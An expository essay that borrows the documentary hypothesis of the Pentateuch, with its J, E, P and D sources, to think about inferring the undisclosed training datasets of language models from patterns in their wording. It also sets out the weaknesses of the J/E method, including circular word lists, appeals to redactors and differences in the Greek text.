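# Identifying training-data sources from verbal signatures: the J and E method applied to language models

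## The sources of a book and the sources of a model

Source criticism is the study of which earlier writings went into a text that survives only in its combined form. Its best-known subject is the Pentateuch, the first five books of the Hebrew Bible. Jewish tradition holds that God dictated them to Moses, while critical scholars think several writers and editors produced them over centuries. For most of the twentieth century, nearly all these scholars accepted the documentary hypothesis, according to which editors combined four older documents to make the Pentateuch. None of the four survives on its own, so the evidence for them comes from the wording and story of the finished books.

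Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pose a similar problem. A developer trains a model on many collections of text and often keeps the list secret, but anyone can read what the model writes. If patterns of wording in Genesis can point to lost documents, patterns of wording in a model's answers might point to undisclosed datasets. A source here is a document behind a composite text or a dataset behind a model. The evidence for a source is a signature, a pattern of wording, style or format that appears more often in that source than in the others. How well the biblical method works on models depends on how each kind of text is produced.

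### Four documents and their editors

Jean Astruc, a French physician, began separating Genesis into strands in the middle of the eighteenth century. In 1780 Johann Eichhorn built on that work and argued that the book combines two sources. One uses the name YHWH for God, and the other uses Elohim, the Hebrew word for "God". The labels J (for Jahwist, from the German spelling of the name) and E (for Elohist) come from this division. Wilhelm de Wette then identified a further source in Deuteronomy, which critics label D. In 1853 Hermann Hupfeld argued that two different writers wrote the passages with Elohim. Critics kept the label E for one of them and gave a fourth label, P for Priestly, to the other, whose chief interest is ritual and the priesthood.

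Julius Wellhausen gave the hypothesis its classical form in the 1870s. In *Prolegomena to the History of Ancient Israel* (English translation 1885), he wrote that the Pentateuch "is no literary unity". He found Deuteronomy the easiest part to separate, because it is essentially an independent law-book, and P the next easiest, because of its stock phrases and its "liking for number, and measure, and formula generally". The rest is a narrative work, JE, in which E survives only in extracts. The traditional dates are the tenth century BCE for J, the ninth for E, the seventh for D and the sixth or fifth for P.

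A redactor is an editor who combined sources and may have changed or added words. The classical hypothesis needs at least three redactors: one joined J and E, another added D, and the last worked in P. Wellhausen also allowed for hybrid and late elements that fit none of the four documents, and he accepted a correction from the Dutch scholar Abraham Kuenen, who had shown that some passages credited to E were later additions that had never belonged to an independent E. In a recent revival of the hypothesis, *The Re-Emergence of Source Criticism*, Baden (2012) posits a single, "almost mechanical" compiler who joined all four documents and made only rare, small adjustments.

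Scholars agree on less now than they did a century ago. Schmid (2021), in *The Neo-Documentarian Manifesto*, reports that nearly all of them still accept that the Pentateuch dates from the first millennium BCE and contains both sources and redactors' work, that P is distinct enough to separate, that the identification of D is fairly secure, and that some of the other material is older than P and some younger. They disagree on whether to keep J and E at all. Many prefer to speak only of P and non-P, meaning everything else in the first four books.

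Of the four sources the method is meant to separate, critics find J and E the hardest to tell apart, which makes the method a little awkward to borrow. Wellhausen thought E "most closely akin" to J in its matter and outlook. P is easy to identify because its style is unusual. The same is probably true of datasets, so a collection of legal contracts should leave a clearer mark on a model than another collection of ordinary web pages.

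### From training text to a model

A language model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large models have billions of them. Given some text, the formula assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again.

A language model's parameters start out random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sequence of training stages that begins with pretraining. In this stage, developers feed the model large bodies of text and adjust the parameters so that it better predicts each next token. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use for practical tasks. The later stages, together called post-training, shape it into an assistant.

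Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is one fully documented case. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the models and the data for every stage of training. They collected 9.31 trillion tokens of text and made a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion from them. The shares of the collected text below are calculated from the paper's token counts.

| Source | Share of the text collected | Share of the pretraining mix |
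|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 1.5% | 6.89% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 0.4% | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX format | 0.2% | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The right-hand column gives the mixture proportions, the share of the training data that came from each source. The two columns differ because the developers chose the proportions. They trained many very small models, each on a different mix, and used the results to predict how any other mix would perform. They then searched for the best mix, while trying not to repeat any part of the data more than about four to seven times. Code ended up with more than four times its natural share. An estimate of how much code went into a model therefore needs to specify which of the two quantities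 it refers to.

The rows of the table are also less separate than J and P would have been. Schmid defines a source in biblical studies as a literary document that once stood alone. The mathematics pages in Olmo 3, however, are a subset of Common Crawl that other researchers had selected and reprocessed, so the same page could have gone into either row. The web archive also contains many duplicates. When Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies from their filtered crawl, it shrank from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Datasets are categories drawn up for convenience, and their boundaries need not match any difference in style.

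Pretraining on this mix took most of the computing. The model was then trained on a further 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Post-training began with fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good responses.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the fine-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt and people rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on those predictions, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the result of the check can serve as the reward.

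In this stage the model learns from text it has written itself, which matters for attribution. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source". Rewards cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes, but they can make a rare habit common. Suppose a base model opens one answer in a thousand with a compliment to the user, and the people who rank its answers prefer the ones that do. After training, the model may open its answers this way constantly. The wording of the compliment then comes from the pretraining text, and its frequency comes from the rankings.

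A model can also learn from another model through distillation, in which developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which traces how open models spread and descend from one another, lists distillation in its catalogue of training methods alongside pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and includes entries for "Unsure" and "Undisclosed". A turn of phrase in the student may come from the teacher's own training data. The Pentateuch has a rough parallel in D, whose author, according to Wellhausen, depended on JE. An expression typical of J could therefore appear in Deuteronomy without a redactor having put it there.

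### Authorship, proportion and cause

"Which source is this from?" can mean three things. For a single verse, it is a question of authorship, or who wrote the passage. For a whole book, it may be a question of proportion, such as how much of Genesis belongs to P. For a feature of the text, such as Genesis having two creation stories, it is a question of cause, or which source is responsible for the feature and whether the feature would be there without that source.

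In the Pentateuch, answering the question of authorship also answers the other two. A critic who has assigned every verse to a source can count verses to get the proportions. Causes are nearly as easy to find. Genesis has two creation stories because the one that opens the book comes from P and the one about Adam and Eve comes from J. Without P, the opening story would be missing, and J's would read much as it does now.

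With language models, the three questions can have different answers. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines two kinds of attribution, corroborative and contributive. Corroborative attribution looks for a text that matches or supports what the model wrote. That text can be one the model never saw in training, and the answer would be the same if a different model had written the same sentence. This is close to the question of authorship but weaker, because a match alone does not show where the words came from.

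Contributive attribution concerns cause. It compares the actual model with an imaginary one that the developers trained without the source. Write D for the whole training data and s for one source. One way to express the counterfactual effect of s on an answer y to a prompt x is

effect of s = log p(y | x, trained on D) − log p(y | x, trained on D without s)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. A positive number means that s made the answer more likely. Worledge and colleagues define the measure through the loss, the usual score for prediction errors in training, which for a language model is just the negative logarithm of this probability.

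They also propose a version based on meaning. For example, a model asked for the diameter of the moon outputs "3,475 kilometers". If the model without s would have output "3,475,000 meters", then s made no difference to the claim, but it did if the output would have been "At least 3,000 kilometers".

The training text that influenced an output can differ from the text that resembles it. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for estimating influence sometimes flag training text unrelated to the output's content. Text can also match an output without having much individual influence on it. If thousands of web pages give the moon's diameter, every one of them matches the answer. Deleting any single page would probably change nothing, though deleting all of them might. It therefore often makes more sense to ask about the effect of a whole dataset than of a single document.

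### Copied verses and generated sentences

According to the documentary hypothesis, a redactor copied from existing documents. Each verse therefore usually came from one document, and there is a true answer as to which one, even if nobody can now find it. This applies most strictly to the compiler Baden describes. It applies less well if scribes kept expanding and reworking an existing text, as many of Schmid's European colleagues think, although particular people would still have written each verse.

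A language model has no documents to hand when it writes. It has parameters, which all the training data shaped, and the same parameters produce every sentence. A little mathematics shows what this does to the idea of a source. Suppose that the pretraining text comes from several sources, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Pretraining favours parameters that predict the whole mixture well, and the best possible predictor of a mixture is

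p(next token | text so far) = Σₖ P(k | text so far) × pₖ(next token | text so far)

The last factor, pₖ, is the probability that source k would continue the text that way. The factor before it is the probability that a text with this beginning comes from source k, which depends on the source's share of the mixture and on how typical the beginning is of that source. The sum runs over all the sources. Pretraining moves a model toward roughly this ideal, but real models only approximate it, and post-training moves them away from it.

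In a hypothetical corpus, source A supplies 90% of the text and source B supplies 10%. Where either word would fit, "whilst" appears instead of "while" 1% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. If nothing in the text so far hints at either source, the ideal model writes "whilst" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049. Source B contributes 0.040 of that, or about 82%, and source A contributes 0.009. A particular "whilst" still can't be attributed to B, because the model didn't copy it from either source, and the next token results from another such sum.

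So the question of authorship rarely applies to models. It does apply when a model reproduces a passage word for word from its training text, and a search tool such as *OLMoTrace* (2025) can find that passage if the training data is open.

The question of proportion still applies to a model, because the rate of 4.9% depends on each source's share of the text. If source B had supplied 20% of the text, the ideal model would write "whilst" 8.8% of the time. A large sample of output can therefore hold information about the mixture, even though no sentence in it has a source of its own. Since there are no assigned verses to count, an investigator has to infer the shares from the rates. This requires knowing how often each source uses the word and allowing for the possibility that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning later changed the rates.

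Sources are causes of a model, as they are of a book, but their effects on a model are not local. Taking P out of the Pentateuch removes P's verses, whereas taking a dataset out of training changes the parameters and potentially every answer the model gives. The result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the dataset. A model trained without code on fewer total tokens would differ from one trained on more web pages in place of the code. One also cannot infer a source's effect from its share of the training data. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and other task-like data out of the main pretraining mix, partly because there was too little of it to matter at that scale and partly because such data tends to have an outsized effect on test results, which would have made it harder to see the effects of the other sources.

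## How verses are assigned to J or E

Biblical critics work on single verses, and sometimes on half-verses. They divide the text where the wording or the story changes abruptly, then try to match up the pieces. The first sign they used for matching was the name of God.

### Astruc's columns

Astruc published his *Conjectures* about Genesis anonymously in Brussels in 1753 to defend the tradition that the book came from Moses. He argued that Moses had cut older written records into sections and copied each section whole instead of retelling it. If so, a reader could sort the sections back into their original records.

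A. R. S. Kennedy, an Edinburgh professor who summarised Astruc's book for *The Expository Times*, describes how Astruc sorted the passages. Astruc put those that consistently call God Elohim in column A, and those that use only YHWH in column B. He made column C for verses of the flood story that seemed to him to give the same details a third time. In column D he put passages that had neither name and seemed foreign to the history of the Hebrews, and he later divided this column among several smaller documents. He sometimes assigned neighbouring verses to different columns. In Genesis 7, he put verses 19 and 22 in A, verse 20 in C and verse 21 in B.

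He did this in French, using a Geneva Bible of 1610 that distinguished the two names more clearly than the Latin Vulgate did. The method also works with most English Bibles, which print YHWH as "the LORD" and Elohim as "God".

Astruc had evidence besides the names. Genesis has two accounts each of the creation and the flood, and it relates some events out of order. The columns removed many of the repetitions and put the events back in sequence, which he thought was the theory's greatest advantage. He also defied anyone to find a good reason why a single author of the whole book would have varied the names.

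### Why the name works only up to a point

Astruc noticed that the alternation of names stops at about Exodus 3. He supposed that Moses was by then describing his own life and used Elohim only occasionally, for variety. Later critics found a better explanation in two passages of Exodus.

In Exodus 3, Moses asks God what name to tell the Israelites. God answers "I am who I am" in verse 14 and gives the name YHWH in verse 15. In Exodus 6:2–3, God tells Moses that he appeared to Abraham, Isaac and Jacob as El Shaddai, traditionally translated "God Almighty", but did not make himself known to them as YHWH. Yet in Genesis 15:7 God introduces himself to Abraham as YHWH, and in Genesis 4:26 people already call on that name in the time of Adam's grandson. Astruc reconciled these passages by saying that the patriarchs knew the name but not its full meaning. Kennedy considers this "anything but satisfactory"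 because it goes against the plain sense of Exodus 6.

Critics assign Exodus 3:14–15 to E and Exodus 6:2–3 to P. As Carpenter and Harford (1902), in *The Composition of the Hexateuch*, put it, one document uses YHWH freely from the beginning of human history, while two others seem to treat it as a name first revealed to Moses. An author who was going to narrate that revelation had a reason to avoid the name until then. J's author had no such reason. This gives the following pattern for the narrator's own words:

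| Part of the story | J | E | P | What YHWH rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Exodus 3:15 | YHWH | Elohim | Elohim | E and P |
| From there to Exodus 6:2 | YHWH | Either | Elohim | P |
| After Exodus 6:3 | YHWH | Either | Mostly YHWH | Nothing |

Most of the Pentateuch falls in the bottom row. Before Exodus 3, YHWH in the narration is strong evidence against E, but Elohim is weaker evidence against J, especially in dialogue. In J's story of the garden of Eden, the narrator calls God "YHWH Elohim", while the serpent and the woman say "Elohim". Assigning their conversation to E on that basis would split a coherent scene between two sources.

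### Taking P out first

Even where the rule works, a verse that uses Elohim could come from either E or P. Astruc's column A therefore mixed the two. According to the verse list in the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Astruc, Jean*, it held the seven-day creation, the genealogy in Genesis 5 and Abraham's purchase of a tomb in Genesis 23, all of which critics now assign to P. It also held most of Genesis 20 and the start of the near-sacrifice of Isaac in Genesis 22, which they assign to E.

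Hupfeld placed the division between P and E at about Genesis 20. He grouped most of the earlier Elohim passages with the priestly laws, which have similar lists and figures, and assigned nearly all the later Elohim stories to E, whose narrative style resembles J's.

To remove P, a critic needs signs that don't depend on the divine name. P has a recurring heading, "these are the generations of", and it gives exact ages and dates. In P's Genesis passages, God introduces himself as El Shaddai, the name Exodus 6:3 refers back to. P also repeats certain phrases. Friedman (2005), in *The Bible with Sources Revealed*, counts eleven uses of "in that very day" in the Pentateuch and assigns ten to P and the other, Deuteronomy 32:48, to a redactor imitating P.

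These signs can outweigh the divine name. Genesis 17 begins with YHWH appearing to Abraham and then uses Elohim for the rest of the chapter. Astruc divided it after verse 2. Critics now usually assign the whole chapter to P because of the name El Shaddai, the ages and the command to circumcise. They treat the single YHWH as a slip by a copyist or editor.

Critics first set aside Deuteronomy, then take out P, and then take out J wherever the narration uses YHWH before Exodus 3. E comes last, and Larue (1968), in *Old Testament Life and Literature*, defines it broadly as the literature that remains once P, D and J are removed. A source defined this way collects the mistakes of all the earlier steps. For example, a verse of P that a critic misses will probably end up in E.

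### One story told three times

Three times in Genesis, a patriarch staying in a foreign place says that his wife is his sister. The three stories show how critics combine divine names with other evidence.

In Genesis 12:10, a famine drives Abram, later renamed Abraham, to Egypt. He asks his wife Sarai to pass as his sister, because he expects the Egyptians to kill him for her (verses 11–13). Pharaoh takes her into his house (14–15) and gives Abram animals and slaves (16). YHWH then strikes Pharaoh's household with plagues (17), and Pharaoh rebukes Abram and sends the couple away (18–20). The only divine name in the story, YHWH in verse 17, points to J.

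In Genesis 20, Abraham makes the same claim in Gerar, and its king, Abimelech, takes Sarah (1–2). Elohim warns the king in a dream that she is married, and adds that Abraham is a prophet who can pray for him (3–7). The king confronts Abraham (8–10), who replies that he expected no fear of God in Gerar and that Sarah really is his half-sister (11–13). The king returns her with gifts (14–16). Abraham prays, and God heals the king, his wife and his slave women (17). Every divine name up to this point is Elohim, except where the king says "Lord", which does not translate YHWH here. Critics assign the story to E and regard the dream, the word "prophet" and the effort to excuse Abraham as typical of that source.

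Verse 18 says that YHWH had closed every womb in Abimelech's household. Astruc moved this verse to column B, where it doesn't fit because B has nothing about Abimelech taking Sarah. An editor may have added the verse to explain what God had healed in verse 17, or a copyist may have written the wrong name. The Samaritan Pentateuch and some Greek manuscripts give some support to the second explanation, since they have "God" here.

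In Genesis 26, Isaac goes to Gerar because of another famine. YHWH tells him not to go on to Egypt (1–2) and promises him land and descendants (3–5). Isaac settles there (6) and says that his wife Rebekah is his sister (7). Abimelech looks out of a window, sees them behaving like a married couple (8), rebukes Isaac (9–10) and orders his people to leave them alone (11). *Higher Criticism of the Pentateuch* describes the three stories as sharing a plot in which the king takes the wife and God punishes him, but neither happens here. Verses 6–11 contain no divine name. Their assignment to J depends on the name YHWH in verses 2 and 12, and on the assumption that the verses in between come from the same source.

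| Passage | Patriarch and king | Name of God in the narration | Words for a female slave | Usual assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis 12:10–20 | Abraham, Pharaoh | YHWH | *shifhah* | J |
| Genesis 20:1–17 | Abraham, Abimelech | Elohim | *shifhah* (14), *amah* (17) | E |
| Genesis 20:18 | Abraham, Abimelech | YHWH | None | Disputed |
| Genesis 26:1–11 | Isaac, Abimelech | YHWH (2), none in 6–11 | None | J |

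Critics traditionally use two Hebrew words for a female slave as a test, counting *shifhah* as J's word and *amah* as E's. Genesis 20 has both, with *shifhah* in the list of the king's gifts. A critic who relied on this pair alone would have to assign the gifts to a different source from the rest of the story.

Two of the three stories in which a patriarch passes off his wife as his sister go to J, so repetition alone can't prove a second author. A better argument is that dividing the text makes the characters' behavior more plausible. In the undivided text, Abraham repeats a trick that has already gone badly for him, and Abimelech falls for it with both Abraham and Isaac. The division removes both oddities, since in J Abraham deceives Pharaoh and Isaac later deceives Abimelech, while in E Abraham deceives Abimelech. Removing P also helps, because the verse that makes Sarah about ninety before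 Abimelech takes her (17:17) comes from P.

### A sale with no divine name

Genesis 37, in which Joseph's brothers get rid of him, never mentions God. Astruc put the whole chapter in column A and put chapter 39, which uses the name YHWH, in column B. As a result, column B says that an Egyptian official called Potiphar bought Joseph from "the Ishmaelites" (39:1), but has no account of how they got him.

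The chapter is confusing in its present form. Reuben persuades his brothers to put Joseph in a pit instead of killing him, and a few verses later Judah argues against killing him all over again. Midianites pull Joseph out and, apparently, sell him to Ishmaelites. Reuben is then shocked to find the pit empty. Finally, the Midianites sell Joseph to Potiphar, although they no longer have him. Sandler (2014), in *Encountering the Documentary Hypothesis in the Joseph Story*, an introduction by an amateur scholar, sets out the usual solution:

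| Event | J | E |
|---|---|---|
| The brothers plan to kill Joseph | 37:19–20 | 37:18 |
| One brother objects | Judah proposes a sale (26–27) | Reuben proposes leaving him in a pit, and means to rescue him (21–22) |
| The brothers act | They strip off his tunic (23), see Ishmaelites coming (25b) and sell him to them (28b) | They put him in the pit (24) and sit down to eat (25a) |
| Midianites appear | No | They pull Joseph out of the pit (28a) |
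| The aftermath | The brothers dip the tunic in goat's blood, and Jacob mourns (31–35) | Reuben finds the pit empty (29–30) |
| Potiphar gets Joseph | From the Ishmaelites (39:1) | From the Midianites (37:36) |

The crucial cut is in the middle of verse 28. In the combined text, the "they" who pull Joseph out and sell him seem to be the Midianites. After the cut, the sale directly follows the brothers' agreement with Judah in verse 27, so the brothers are the sellers. The Midianites come while the brothers are eating, which is why Reuben is surprised.

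Schwartz (2012), in *How the Compiler of the Pentateuch Worked*, counts six irreconcilable contradictions and eight disruptions in the chapter, and argues that each interrupted thread later resumes "precisely where it was abandoned". In Sandler's version of the division, the threads resume almost that precisely. In J, the brothers exclaim that the dreamer is coming before the text says they saw him. In E, they seize Joseph, but the text doesn't mention his arrival. Still, it seems unlikely that a single confused story would divide into two nearly complete ones, even if apparent inconsistencies can have other causes, as McAffee argues in *The Sale of Joseph in Genesis 37:18–26*.

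The division also fits later chapters that were not used to make it. In Genesis 40:15, Joseph tells a fellow prisoner that he was stolen from the land of the Hebrews, which fits a kidnapping by Midianites better than a sale by his brothers. In 42:22, Reuben talks as if Joseph were dead. In chapter 45, Joseph reveals himself twice in a row. In 45:3 he asks whether his father is still alive, which is strange because Judah has just spoken at length about their father. In 45:4 he calls himself the brother "whom you sold into Egypt". Sandler assigns the question to E and the mention of the sale to J.

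Critics can separate the two stories by plot, but they need other evidence to label them J and E. The Ishmaelite story leads into chapter 39, where YHWH is with Joseph in Potiphar's house, so critics call it J. Many also place J in the southern kingdom of Judah and E in the northern kingdom of Israel, which would explain why Judah is the more sensible brother in J.

The compiler may have changed one place name. In 37:14, Jacob sends Joseph from the valley of Hebron to Shechem as if it were a short walk, but the journey would take about three days. Hebron is also in the hills. Sandler reports that Schwartz suspects the verse originally named some other valley. The compiler would have changed it to agree with 35:27, where Jacob is at Hebron.

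### The vocabulary pairs

Where a passage has neither a divine name nor a contradiction, critics have traditionally turned to lists of words. These are the standard pairs for J and E:

| Meaning | J | E | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mountain where God gives the law | Sinai | Horeb, or "the Mountain of God" | Friedman counts Sinai 20 times in J and P, and the other names 14 times in E and D |
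| Earlier inhabitants of the land | Canaanites | Amorites | J and E respectively, according to Larue; lists of peoples in Exodus 3:8 and 3:17 have both |
| Moses' father-in-law | Reuel | Jethro | Reuel in Exodus 2:18 and Numbers 10:29; Jethro in Exodus 3, 4 and 18 |
| A female slave | *shifhah* | *amah* | Both in Genesis 20 |

The mountain's name has the strongest numerical support. Friedman finds no exception in thirty-four occurrences, though other critics have divided Exodus differently and assigned some mentions of Sinai to E. His count also groups J with P and E with D, so "Sinai" points to J only after P has been ruled out. The names of Moses' father-in-law are too rare to settle much by themselves, with Reuel named in that role in only two verses.

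The pairs are stronger evidence when several of them change together. Moses' father-in-law is Reuel in Exodus 2:18 but Jethro in Exodus 3:1, where Moses leads Jethro's flock to Horeb, "the mountain of God". In Exodus 3:4, YHWH sees Moses turn aside to look at the burning bush, and Elohim calls to him from it. Many critics divide that verse between J and E.

### Converging signs

The best-known argument for the method rests on this kind of agreement. In *Thoughts about the Documentary Hypothesis*, Friedman (2017) argues that when critics sort the doublets into groups, each group contains the expected divine name and characteristic terms, and the contradictions disappear. He acknowledges that a single author can use two names for God or tell two similar stories. But explaining each oddity separately requires a new explanation every time, while the hypothesis covers nearly all of them with a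 few assumptions.

Several signs that agree are much stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent. Suppose a passage is equally likely to be from J or E, and it contains three signs, each four times as common in E as in J. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply, and the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1 in favour of E, or about 98%. If the signs always occur together, for example because an editor standardised several names at once, the second and third add no evidence, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. The same calculation applies to the signatures of datasets, where a shared format can easily make several signs appear together.

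Friedman reports that only three of the two thousand occurrences of El, Elohim and YHWH in the standard Hebrew text break the pattern. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of those occurrences come after Exodus 6, where any source may use YHWH, so they had little chance of being exceptions. The real test is the few hundred occurrences in Genesis and the first chapters of Exodus, but critics used the names to help divide those chapters into sources.

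Friedman prefers newer evidence to "old claims" like the two words for a handmaid. He relies on the continuity of each source when read alone, on ancient Near Eastern texts that editors combined in a similar way, and on the history of the Hebrew language. The language evidence can separate J and E from P and D, but not from each other, because he places both in the same early stage of Hebrew.

### Plot before style

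Baden and Schwartz would start from the story rather than from vocabulary. Baden identifies an author by a consistent set of claims about who did what, when, where and how. If two claims contradict each other, the critic should consider a second author; otherwise there is no reason to divide the text, whatever words it uses. Any biblical author could use any Hebrew word, so a critic can use a word list to describe a source that has already been isolated, but not to decide which source a verse belongs to.

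Baden also drops the older assumption that the sources all told the same stories, which led critics to pull verses out of coherent passages in the expectation of finding a second version. Under his rule, the word *shifhah* is no reason to cut out Genesis 20:14. Nor is the name YHWH a reason to cut out 20:18, since nothing in that verse conflicts with the story. Schmid objects to other parts of Baden's approach, including the idea that the compiler worked mechanically.

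Genesis 37 suits the rule well because its two stories conflict with each other. Genesis 20 is harder because it is a complete episode, and judging by the plot alone, Abraham could have tried the same trick twice. The conflict appears only in later chapters. In Genesis 21:22–32, Abraham and Abimelech swear an oath at a well, and the place is named Beersheba. In Genesis 26:26–33, Isaac and Abimelech swear an oath, Isaac's servants find water, and Beersheba is named again. The speakers in the first scene call God Elohim, while Abimelech's party in the second calls him YHWH. Astruc had already put the two scenes in different columns.

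## What divine names, doublets and style cannot show

The two oath scenes at Beersheba are typical of the best evidence for J and E, because the name of God changes when the story is repeated. In *The Divine Names in Genesis*, Skinner (1914) lists three more cases: the stories in which a patriarch passes off his wife as his sister, the two accounts of the slave Hagar leaving Abraham's household (chapters 16 and 21), and the two explanations of Joseph's name in 30:23–24. Each time, one version has YHWH and another has Elohim. Skinner, who was defending the documentary hypothesis, grants that one writer might record two versions of an event without noticing, but finds it hard to believe that the same writer would always use a different divine name in each.

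The pattern could still be a coincidence. If one author wrote all four pairs and chose the name for each version by tossing a coin, the names would differ in all four pairs one time in sixteen. Critics also decided which stories to count as pairs. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether other evidence agrees with the names and is independent of them.

### Word lists and circular reasoning

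The reasoning is circular when a critic sorts passages by divine name, lists the words that are more common in one pile, and then cites the list as confirmation. Any division of a long book will produce such a list. If the critic sorted the passages by coin toss, compared the frequencies of 1,000 words, and counted a word as distinctive when chance would produce so large a difference only 5% of the time, about fifty words would qualify. The circularity is worse if the critic also uses the list to assign passages without a divine name, because those passages will then naturally contain the words on it.

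Umberto Cassuto's *The Documentary Hypothesis* (2006), a translation of lectures he published in Hebrew in 1941, is the best-known attack on this kind of evidence. Gottlieb's outline of the lectures, also titled *The Documentary Hypothesis*, includes an example about the Hebrew verb for fathering a child. The verb has two forms, *yalad* and *holid*, which critics assign to J and P respectively. But the list of Cain's descendants in Genesis 4, which uses *yalad*, contains no divine name. Cassuto charges that critics assigned such passages to J because of the verb and then called the verb typical of J.

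He also had a grammatical explanation. In the verb form Hebrew uses to advance a narrative, only *holid* can have a father as its subject. The long genealogies in chapters 5 and 11 therefore had to use it, whoever wrote them. A defender can answer by looking only at places where the grammar allows a choice. One is Genesis 25:19, "Abraham fathered Isaac", which critics assign to P and which uses *holid*. This verse is relevant evidence, though a single verse proves little.

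Genre can also be mistaken for authorship. P tends to put the smaller part of a number first, as in "fifty and two hundred", while J and E put the larger part first. Cassuto replied that records use the first order and stories use the second. Critics assign most of the records to P, which could explain its usual order. P's few stories provide a test. In one of them, Genesis 17, Abraham is "ninety and nine" (verse 24), with the larger part first, as Cassuto's rule predicts.

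Skinner had already answered the general charge of circularity. He argued that critics used the names as a tentative clue, and would have lost interest in it long ago if it had produced no results. In the flood story, it helped them separate two accounts that differ in their events as well as their vocabulary. In one, forty days of rain cause the flood, and Noah takes clean animals by sevens. In the other, the fountains of the deep break open, the waters rise for 150 days, and Noah takes one pair of every species. Hupfeld's separation of P from E is an even better test, because the divine name could not have guided him.

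However, these successes all concern P. Skinner concedes that separating J from E is the only part of the hypothesis that depends largely on the divine names, and that this separation is often uncertain even when the names are used.

To find an independent marker for J and E, critics would have to choose it without looking at the divine names. The marker would also need a different cause from the names, since a single editor or a change of genre can alter both the name and the vocabulary. Ideally, a critic would draw up a list of markers from one part of Genesis and test it, unchanged, on another. The contradictions in the sale of Joseph nearly meet these conditions because that chapter contains no divine name. But Schmid warns that plot, style and theology often suggest different divisions of the text, and the critic then has to choose between them.

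### Blaming an editor

In Genesis 22, God tests Abraham by telling him to sacrifice his son Isaac. Ska (2013), in *Genesis 22*, gives the three main reasons why critics long considered the story typical of E: the name Elohim, the theme of the "fear of God", and the absence of a God who looks or behaves like a human being. Elohim occurs five times, in verses 1, 3, 8, 9 and 12. But YHWH also occurs five times. It appears in verse 11, where an angel of YHWH stops Abraham, and in verses 15 and 16, where the angel speaks again. Verse 14 has it twice, in the name Abraham gives the place and in a saying about it.

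Many critics regard the angel's second speech as a later addition, which leaves three uses of YHWH to explain. Some attribute these to a redactor. Ska asks why such a redactor would have been so inconsistent, since he could just as easily have changed the "fear of God" in verse 12 to the "fear of YHWH".

The awkward verses are also hard to remove altogether. In verse 8, Abraham tells Isaac that God will see to the lamb, and the place name in verse 14, "YHWH sees", depends on that remark. According to TheTorah's *The Binding of Isaac’s Inner-Biblical Exegesis*, the author also meant the dialogue in verses 11–12 to correspond to the one in verses 1–2. A critic can still suppose that only the name changed. TheTorah's *The Sacrifice of Isaac in Context* makes such a proposal and admits that it may look like special pleading, but defends it on the grounds that the name YHWH is closely connected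 with J's theology of mercy.

In his introduction to Cassuto's lectures, Joshua Berman complains that when a name appears in the wrong source, critics blame a careless redactor rather than count it as a flaw in the theory. Gottlieb's outline has similar examples involving the way God appears. Critics held that God appears in person in J but in dreams and visions in E. In Genesis 15:1, however, the word of YHWH comes to Abram in a vision. Hermann Gunkel, an influential German critic, removed the word "vision" to resolve this. In 26:24, YHWH appears to Isaac at night, and critics removed the whole verse.

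Ancient editors did change divine names, so the explanation isn't absurd. The books of Chronicles retell much of Samuel and Kings. Skinner lists nineteen places where Chronicles has Elohim and the older book has YHWH, plus eleven more in the phrase "house of God". Someone must have changed the name each time, either when writing Chronicles or when compiling the older books.

If an editor could have changed any name anywhere, the division would fit every possible text. To make it testable, a critic has to limit the editor in advance, for example by setting an error rate. Suppose editors and copyists changed 5% of the names, each independently of the others. A passage with eight names would then have three or more wrong only about 0.6% of the time. Genesis 22 without the second speech has three wrong names out of eight, so it would count heavily against E. But this chapter is famous for being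 awkward, so a fairer test would count the wrong names in everything assigned to E. A rate well above 5% would count against the division.

Another way is to limit the editor's motives. Baden's compiler makes small adjustments only to help join the documents, and joining them does not require YHWH in 22:11. Under this rule, the verse counts against assigning the whole story to E. However, Baden also allows for glosses and theological revisions by other people, and a critic who can attribute the name to one of these can still assign the whole story to E.

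### Different names in the Greek

Copyists and translators, as well as editors, could have changed a name. The Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation, normally has *kyrios* (Lord) for YHWH and *theos* (God) for Elohim, but it often departs from this pattern. In 1912 Johannes Dahse, a German pastor, argued from these differences that the names vary with the text's transmission and have nothing to do with source documents. He thought they followed the division of Genesis into portions for reading in the synagogue. His ally Harold Wiener, an English barrister, believed that scholars could hardly ever know which name was original. The dispute continued into 1914, when Wiener replied to Skinner in *The Pentateuchal Text, the Divine Appellations, and the Documentary Theory*.

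The standard Greek text of Genesis differs from the Hebrew in about sixty of about 320 relevant divine names, or three in sixteen. Skinner had previously estimated one in seven, and he accepted that the problem was bigger than he had thought. The differences are concentrated in chapters 2–10. Skinner admitted that critics could not separate the sources there if they relied on the names alone and accepted only those on which the two texts agree. In some later chapters, the rate falls to about one in eleven.

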